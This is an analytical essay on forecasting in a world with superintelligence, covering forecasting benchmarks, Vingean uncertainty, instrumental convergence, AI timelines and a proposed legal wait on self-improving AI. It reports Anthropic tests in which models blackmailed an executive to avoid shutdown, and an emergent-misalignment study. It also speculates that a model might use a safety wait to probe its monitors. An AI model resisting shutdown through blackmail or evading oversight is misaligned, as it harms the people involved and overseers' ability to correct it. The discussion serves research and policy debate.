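AI systems already forecast elections, prices and wars, and they do it with probabilities. One common way to score them is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If you give an event a 70% chance, you score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the real chance is *q* and you say *p*, you can expect to score

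(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The Brier score measures a forecast's error, so lower is better. Its expected value is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, plus an amount that depends only on the true chance. A forecaster who states the true chance exactly removes the first part, but no forecaster can remove the second. For a quantum event with a real chance of one half, the second part is 0.25, so no forecaster can expect to score better than that. A superintelligence would get its best expected score by saying 50%, as we would.

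ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

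The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. ForecastBench also gives its entrants the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, so a system can do well by copying that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price by 11 August, after adjusting for the number of entrants.

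Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which professional human forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. The table gives the average score of a team of the best AI systems against the human team. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the humans |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
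| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Wilson (2026) adds in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system that summer. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and nobody has yet been able to test AI systems properly on forecasts several years ahead.

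They also seem weaker at predicting what would follow if something else happened first, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought in November that the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at this. An agent trying to steer events needs this skill more than any other, because it has to compare what would happen with and without its action.

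All of these systems forecast in human terms. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that when the blogger Scott Alexander asked one whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, it gave a 7% chance. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that trials and approvals would leave little time. Metaculus gives its own AI systems today's date and asks them how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how probable the event is.

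This is only some evidence about a superintelligence, since people wrote the instructions and most of the text these systems learned from. A more capable system might prefer other terms when nobody is asking it questions. But a system needs to do more than follow the format to earn a good score. One of the spring questions was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026. A system that consistently misunderstood "before" would have lost points on questions like that.

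## Predicting a mind more capable than one's own

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge sold a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, and later tried to write a similar one about a human. The magazine editor John Campbell turned it down. "Sorry—you can't write this story," his letter began. "Neither can anyone else." Authors can't write down better thoughts than they can have themselves.

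By 1993 Vinge had extended this problem beyond fiction and described an "opaque wall across the future". He expected "a throwing-away of all the human rules", which is close to the second step of the argument about time, that we couldn't describe what a superintelligence does in terms of date, order and cause. Campbell's point was narrower. A novelist who plays chess badly can't invent a champion's best moves, but can easily write that the champion won on Tuesday.

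On a mailing list in 1997, Dan Clemmensen defined the singularity as the point "past which prediction becomes meaningless". Bostrom (1997) replied in *Re: Black Goo* that this definition would make the singularity depend on the observer. If he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power grew explosively and everything else changed very fast.

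### What Vinge's critics thought they could predict

Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed. Max More doubted that fast minds would transform the world quickly, and Hanson doubted that we would find them incomprehensible. Others directly disputed the claim that nobody could predict what came next.

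Bostrom complained that people had bundled together the claims that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would appear, and that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. The first two could be true and the third false. He also noted that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell what any present act will lead to, so there is no reason to try to make that world turn out well. Vinge's own remark that people can still set the initial conditions fits badly with the claim that nothing afterwards can be predicted.

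*Unpredictability of AI* quotes some predictions that Bostrom then made. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would pass the nearest star after about eight and a half years. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economics to explain some of their behaviour. Since people would build the first one, he thought its values would probably come from a fairly short list of those held by influential people at the time. He admitted that we might know what it valued and still not know what the world would look like, since, for example, nobody can say what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

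The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In his view, an event is somewhat predictable whenever we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very likely would. We can also use physics to rule out some futures. In 1982 physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes a similar example, that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

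These exclusions leave an enormous range of futures. Nielsen wasn't sure how much anybody could say about social, political and economic institutions, which is what most people would want to know. But his examples persuaded Vinge that some clear goals would be unattainable even after the singularity. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure would then be attainable.

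While Vinge had compared us to goldfish, the programmer Hal Finney compared us to insects in an open email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects don't understand people, but evolution has given them habits that work as a rough model of a world that includes people. A butterfly flies away from anything large, which helps it escape a child with a net. Ants and lice do very well around us. Finney thought we might likewise predict a few simple things about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts.

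This is right, but not very comforting. Natural selection shaped insects' habits over millions of years, and we have no comparable history with superintelligences. The butterfly also can't foresee a decision to build a car park on its meadow. Similarly, our forecasts could be meaningful and mostly correct but still miss the most important event.

In his replies, Vinge softened his claim to say that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and called this mild version "very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong version, though he said he had no decisive argument for it. He also thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. He ranked several scenarios by how likely he found them, which would be impossible if the future were completely unpredictable.

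### Knowing the result without the moves

A good argument supports part of what Vinge said. If you always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was about to move, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI safety, generalises from this that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

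Yet the better a player is, the more confident we can be about who will win. Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

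The best chess programs are probably 700 or 800 rating points ahead of the best human, though people and programs are rated on separate lists. If you could guess each of such a program's moves half the time, your chance of guessing all its moves in a 40-move game would be about one in a trillion, but you could still correctly predict the winner against a human nearly every time. Being unsure what an agent will do but confident about the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

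Your confidence that a stronger game-playing program will win doesn't come from having good odds on each of its moves. Suppose that before every move you write down your odds for each legal option, and somebody builds a second program that picks at random according to those odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would bet on the first to win and the second to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the random program makes it, but if the stronger program makes it, you have probably missed something.

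In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You have no idea which way he will turn at each junction, but you are confident enough of arriving that you booked the flight. A reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom. Another replied that you can predict where the pinball ends up from the odds of each bounce alone, but you can't predict your arrival at the airport unless you know your friend is trying to get you there.

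When the gap in ability is small, the result is uncertain too. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, the expected score for a player rated about 58 Elo points higher. Its programmers knew it would try to win every game, but it won two of the six.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* turns the chess argument into a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict its decisions.

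Yampolskiy's proof covers only predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that people may still do better than chance. Even if nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, people may be able to predict most of them. For example, a superintelligence will presumably say four if asked for the sum of two and two.

It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict an agent must be as intelligent as it is. A reader of the Arbital article pointed out that you could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. Nobody would say that this made you a great chess player, any more than the man in Searle's Chinese room had learned Chinese. Arbital avoids the problem by excluding help from machines, and in practice working by hand would take too long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute, without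 sleep, you would need about 380 years for each second of its computation.

Yampolskiy suggests that our surprise should grow roughly in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That may be true of individual moves, but the table shows that the result of a game is hardest to predict when the players are evenly matched and becomes easier to predict as the gap widens.

His proof doesn't establish his further conclusion that nobody will ever make AI completely safe, because a designer can rule out some kinds of behaviour without predicting any particular act. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could make sure that it never moved a bishop like a knight. Making sure that an AI never harms anybody would be far harder, because no one has managed to write that rule down precisely.

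Even if the proof were sound, it wouldn't support the argument about time. It applies to every player who is better than you, including those who share all your ideas about clocks and causes, and you can record each of their moves in ordinary notation as soon as they make it. A superintelligence designing an even more capable successor would have the same trouble. Arbital says that any such designer would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do. The superintelligence would therefore also have a use for forecasts of results, made in terms that both minds shared.

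### What a forecaster has to know

To predict the result of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, you need to know what the agent wants. A driver's knowledge of the city won't get you to your flight if he intends to kidnap you.

You also need to know how good the agent is at the particular task, against the particular opponent. Ratings are based on past games and can mislead when an opponent tries something new. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It found a way of surrounding KataGo's stones that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 out of 15 games against a version of KataGo. Anyone relying on the ratings would have given him almost no chance. A superintelligence would have no track record for us to consult,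 and it might have weaknesses like KataGo's that neither we nor it had found.

A superintelligence may also have more options than a forecaster considers. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the game. But suppose the player is a computer that can turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent. Someone who knew everything about the game could still be wrong to predict a draw, because they had considered only the moves on the board.

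Finally, you have to be able to recognise the result, but not necessarily the method. Arbital's example is an 11th-century household that wants to keep cool. They would understand why someone might run river water over the walls, but a drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they don't know the physics. If an engineer installed one anyway, they would notice that the house was cooler, and the forecast "This room will be cool at noon on Midsummer Day" would mean the same to them as to the engineer.

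A superintelligence might pursue a goal that we could state only vaguely, such as making the world better. We could confidently predict that it would succeed and still not know what observations would show we were right. The forecast "life will be richer in 2040" has the same problem. This gives a little support to the claim that forecasts would lose their meaning, but the vagueness comes from our word "better" and would remain even if the superintelligence understood time as we do.

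### When nobody knows the goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on an island. He nevertheless lists three ways to predict what one would want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they meant it to want. If it is copied from a person's brain, it may keep some of that person's motives. And if we know neither its design nor its origin, we can ask what would be useful to it whatever its goal.

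The last idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, protect their goals from change and acquire resources, unless somebody deliberately counteracts these tendencies. Bostrom's list is much the same, with better technology as a separate item. A mind that wants more decimals of pi and a mind that wants to cure malaria both need computers and electricity, and neither will make much progress if somebody switches it off. So a forecaster who knew nothing about a superintelligence's goals might still predict that it would use more electricity in 2041 than in 2040.

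Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals might gather resources without limit, even for a modest purpose. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use everything else it could get to keep checking the count. But he gives many exceptions to the subgoals he predicts. More intelligence isn't always useful enough to justify the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva uses its brain to find a rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of that brain. An agent might change its goals on purpose so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might have little reason to seek resources if rivals had already taken everything worth having. Bostrom also warns that we could predict only the subgoals, not how a superintelligence would pursue them, because it could find ways that would never occur to us.

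### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting that AI systems will take permanent control from humanity requires a third and much stronger claim, that they will pursue power to that degree whatever it does to us.

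*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that what helps with one goal may not help with an agent's whole set of goals. For example, a hospital's AI system might have the goals of treating patients and obeying the hospital's board. Staying switched on serves the first goal but conflicts with the second if the board orders a shutdown. We can't predict what the system will do in that case unless we know how much weight it gives to each goal.

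Some researchers have tried to use mathematics to predict how a more capable mind would act. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about how often an agent does best by keeping its options open. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two positions and stay in whichever it prefers. If it values the three outcomes differently, it can rank them in six ways. Shutdown comes first in two of these rankings, so entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 positions, entering it would be best in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues conjectured from their results that patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

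Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 900 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways and from which it can never return. By the same method of counting states, about 90% of agents would now choose Dreamland over the room with 99 positions. If that prediction is good, adding such states would easily remove the danger. If it is bad because any sensible agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are all much the same, then counting states was never a good way to predict what agents do. Either way, the theorem describes what happens when you shuffle an agent's values, but a real agent acts on the values it has.

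Defenders can answer that they don't need the theorem. Thorstad's values stop him from robbing banks, but a developer would have to get such values into a machine reliably, and training can go wrong. In one experiment he describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys turned out to be pursuing the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that broadly trained systems are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

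That is weak evidence, since what a model says it would do may differ from what it does. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models handled email for an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in 79% or more. Somebody who had read Omohundro in 2008 could have predicted this. But the researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid shutdown, and the models had learned from human writing, including many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

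Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a shipping line is worth more than a television network to somebody who wants to move grain, and less to somebody who wants to win an election. He thinks the idea predicts more about the agents that worry people most, those with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because control of everything includes both the shipping line and the network.

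Thorstad's objections are good reasons to be less confident that a superintelligence would seize control, and they make its behaviour harder to forecast from general principles alone. But they don't support the view that we couldn't describe its behaviour at all. Although the two sides disagree about whether an AI system would let people switch it off, both know what that would look like.

### How well people predict current AI systems

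METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, works much like a chess rating. You can expect a model to do better on tasks shorter than its horizon than on longer ones, without knowing how it will approach any of them.

People can also predict some behaviour they have never seen. A question that leads a model to give dangerous instructions once in a million attempts may never do so during testing, but could when millions of people use the model. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated these tiny probabilities for a small sample of questions, measured how the highest of them rose as the sample grew, and extended the trend. Their forecasts were reasonably accurate for up to a thousand times as many questions.

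Predicting individual answers is harder, and a more capable predictor isn't always a better one. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict simple features of a model's answers, such as whether a number it gave would be even. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly about 32% of the time after training on records of that behaviour. Llama's advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks, and the agents that misjudged their own working times are further evidence that this kind of self-knowledge is limited.

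AI models have already given experts some bad surprises. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, such as praising Nazis or saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting the flawed code, such as a class on computer security.

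Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising, even though they had understood the descriptions.

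## What human forecasts and plans can still do

The argument that a superintelligence's understanding of time would make human forecasts meaningless assumes that, once one exists, events will depend mainly on what it does. That may be true of factories and elections, but a total solar eclipse will cross the United States from California to Florida on 12 August 2045 even if a superintelligence governs the country by then. Forecasts also differ in what evidence would show whether they were right and in how they are most likely to fail.

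| Subject of the forecast | Example | What would settle it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When superintelligence arrives | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Tests against those experts | Inaccuracy |
| Physical limits | No probe launched in 2040 reaches another star before 2044 | The date on which its signal reaches Earth | Inaccuracy, if our physics is wrong |
| Outcomes, given its goals | A system that wants to end malaria halves deaths from it in five years | Death records | Unpredictability, if nobody knows the goals |
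| Institutions and daily life | Most American adults have a paid job in 2040 | Household surveys | Unpredictability, and sometimes loss of meaning |

### When it will arrive

Forecasts of when a superintelligence will arrive cover the period before it exists, so its concept of time can't affect them, but they can still be badly wrong. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). By their definition, such an AI exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so it would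 no longer apply if governments imposed a long pause.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system on general sale would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

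Different definitions explain little of the gap. Lifland and colleagues set the harder standard, an AI that beats the top experts, yet they expect it about twenty years sooner. The panel's question does allow for delay while companies cut costs and panelists make up their minds, and it measures opinion about AI as well as AI itself. After the institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel's first results, a reader found an error connected with this way of framing questions, and the institute revised its report.

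Lifland and colleagues said the biggest single reason they changed their minds was METR's November estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. The panel had answered six months before the estimate appeared, so it could not have taken it into account. The estimate is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does much worse on the messy work inside OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

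So at least one group is probably very wrong. But people can disagree about a date only if they mean something by it, so the dispute is evidence against the literal claim that such forecasts have no meaning. The dispute also doesn't show that everyone is guessing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half, so the experts would have remained quite unsure even if they had all agreed.

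In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months or so and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed 100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

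The AI Futures Project has made the same kind of mistake. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". At the time, their fastest model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup they inferred from METR's report three months later. This was a real test of the model, and its poor result is a reason not to put too much trust in the new date.

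### Limits that would still hold

A superintelligence would need a source of energy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect industry to grow very fast as robots build more robots and power stations. People now produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as that sunlight, the planet would warm by tens of degrees.

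If energy production doubled every year, the heat it released would make the Earth very hot in a little over twelve years. Solar panels would cause much less warming, since most of the sunlight they collect would have heated the ground anyway, but after about thirteen years they would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So however a superintelligence understands time, we can forecast that growth at this rate would slow down, move into space or make the Earth very hot before its fourteenth year.

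The speed of light gives even firmer dates. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a probe launched on 1 January 2040 couldn't arrive before March 2044, and news of its arrival couldn't reach us before the middle of 2048. If the news came earlier, we would know our physics was wrong.

Forecasts like these mostly rule out some outcomes. Energy use could grow 5,000-fold from today's level before it overheated the planet, and we can't predict from physics alone where in that range the world will be in 2040.

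### What it will bring about

If you know what a capable agent wants, you can often predict the result without predicting its moves. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose learning more about what AI systems want by settling in advance what they should do in rare but important cases. For example, a developer might tell a system both to obey the American constitution and to follow the president's orders. The developer would then have to decide what the system should do if an order seems unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. Developers already publish documents that answer some of these questions. If other countries could verify that a system followed such a document, they could forecast how it would behave in a crisis without understanding its reasoning.

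Nobody yet knows how to verify a superintelligence's real goals. If they were unknown, a forecast that it would halve malaria deaths might be no better than a guess, but death records would still show whether the forecast was right.

### Institutions and daily life

Forecasts about how people will live are the most likely to lose their meaning, because they use words like "job" and "friend", which depend on human customs. Some are already vague. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. About 68% of experts expected people to get worse, compared with 51% of superforecasters. It isn't obvious what observation would show who was right. A question about how many close friends people report having would be less interesting but easier to settle.

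An institution might also disappear. Suppose somebody forecasts that the United States Senate will have 100 members in 2040, and by then there is no Senate. Russell's theory of such sentences implies that the forecast was false, but P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that a statement about something that doesn't exist is neither true nor false. In this case, ordinary forecasts come closest to failing in the way the argument about time implies. The forecaster can prevent this by stating how to judge the forecast if there is no Senate.

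Unpredictability is the greater danger here. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce it by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how society would change if AI sped up research in several hypothetical ways, for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). Such conditional forecasts are useful to planners, but they can be checked only if their conditions come true. They can also mislead people who read them as claims about cause. Astral Codex Ten points out that people who ask what would happen if the Democrats won an election usually want to know what the victory would cause. But a forecaster might think disaster more likely if governments pause AI simply because governments would pause it only after something had gone badly wrong, not because the pause would cause the danger.

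So far, forecasts about daily life have held up better than forecasts about AI itself. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and they were right. Institutions change slowly, which makes them easier to predict until something overwhelms them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello to another tree and barely stirs while an army cuts down his forest.

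### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the real crisis, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

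In that version of history, people speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a closer comparison, in which the century keeps its real length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years once it can do the work of human researchers. In the paper's model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or a little less than double every year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power companies used to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the work they got from a given amount of it was growing about tenfold. Even if growth fell to fivefold a year, AI research effort would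 grow about ten-million-fold in a decade.

Slow experiments, such as drug trials, are the weak point in this calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold, and add that the average can still rise if mathematics and computer science advance quickly while medicine advances slowly. Their allowance is a guess, and a century of progress made mostly in mathematics would feel very different from the one that brought antibiotics and aircraft. But even a speedup well short of tenfold would be a problem for planners. If technology moved only three times as fast as usual, an American president in office from January 2029 to January 2033 would see twelve years of change in one term.

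MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait for a superintelligence, if it would share our aims and could solve these problems better than we can. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI may find in an afternoon a few years from now. But other work needs to start sooner. Somebody might use a less capable AI to seize control of a country before a superintelligence exists, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn a subject, even with excellent advice.

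Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having all of it, but once either country had won, it would have no reason to agree to share.

None of these preparations requires knowing when superintelligence will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would show very rapid change had begun, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers' work. Governments could then tie their emergency plans to that event, whether it came in 2027 or 2050. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

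The same reasoning applies to saving for retirement. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that money won't matter by 2045 still has a 40% chance of needing it, and being poor at seventy would be much worse than having saved for nothing.

These plans could still miss the most important problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century's main challenges would have missed many of them. They therefore favour preparations that would help with almost any problem, such as letting civil servants who handle sensitive matters use the best AI systems.

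### Sixty days

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan that depends on calendar time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, 60 days is about 164,000 years of processing time. That is longer than recorded history, and officials could hold only a few meetings in those 60 days, so the wait might seem absurd.

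But the wait is meant to give people time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that he wanted to slow progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". People do much of that work, and 60 days gives them about 43 working days however fast the model runs. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce their November study. A similar study of a new model would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

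A wait in calendar days also has more effect as AI gets faster. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop each model and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cut the development time to a week, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from seven days to 67, making it nearly ten times as long. A 60-day wait measured in processing time would be useless, since a mind running a million times faster than ours would get through it in about five seconds.

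Processing time matters if the model keeps working during the wait, since a model that is switched off gets none. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposed rule would exempt safety work. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version with the same exemption (Parekh, 2026). Using the model for safety work during the wait could be very useful if the model is trustworthy. If it isn't, it could spend the wait looking for weaknesses in the tests and in the systems that monitor it. At a speedup of ten, 14 days would give it 140 days to look, and at a speedup of a million, more than 38,000 years. A regulator worried about this should limit the model's computing power during the wait as well as setting the number of days.

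The wait also wouldn't stop a company from using older models to collect ideas for the next one and trying them all on day 61. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that companies don't do this. If people lose control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the congressman Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

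The critics may be right that the wait is too short. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei himself thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen their safeguards. But the plan still has a point if it makes a bad outcome even slightly less likely, and everyone debating it understands how long the wait would be.

### A future that stops changing

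A superintelligence might make the distant future easier to predict. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list reasons why institutions have changed in the past, including foreign intervention, new technologies that favoured new values, and ageing and death, though AI systems don't have to age. In a summary of the paper, they describe the long-term future as currently unpredictable, but argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

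Preserving the text of a constitution is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in any century. If you keep 21 copies, compare them every century and correct each bit to match the majority, a bit goes wrong only when at least 11 of its copies flip in the same century. The chance of that is about 3 in 100 million billion. A document of a million bits, or roughly 20,000 words, would have about a one-in-three-million chance of acquiring any error in a million years.

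A fast mind might wear out its memory faster. If errors built up with processing time rather than external time, and the mind ran a million times faster than ours, the risk would rise to about 27%. Ten more copies would bring it below one in thirty million. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so a fault that affected all of them at once would be far more dangerous.

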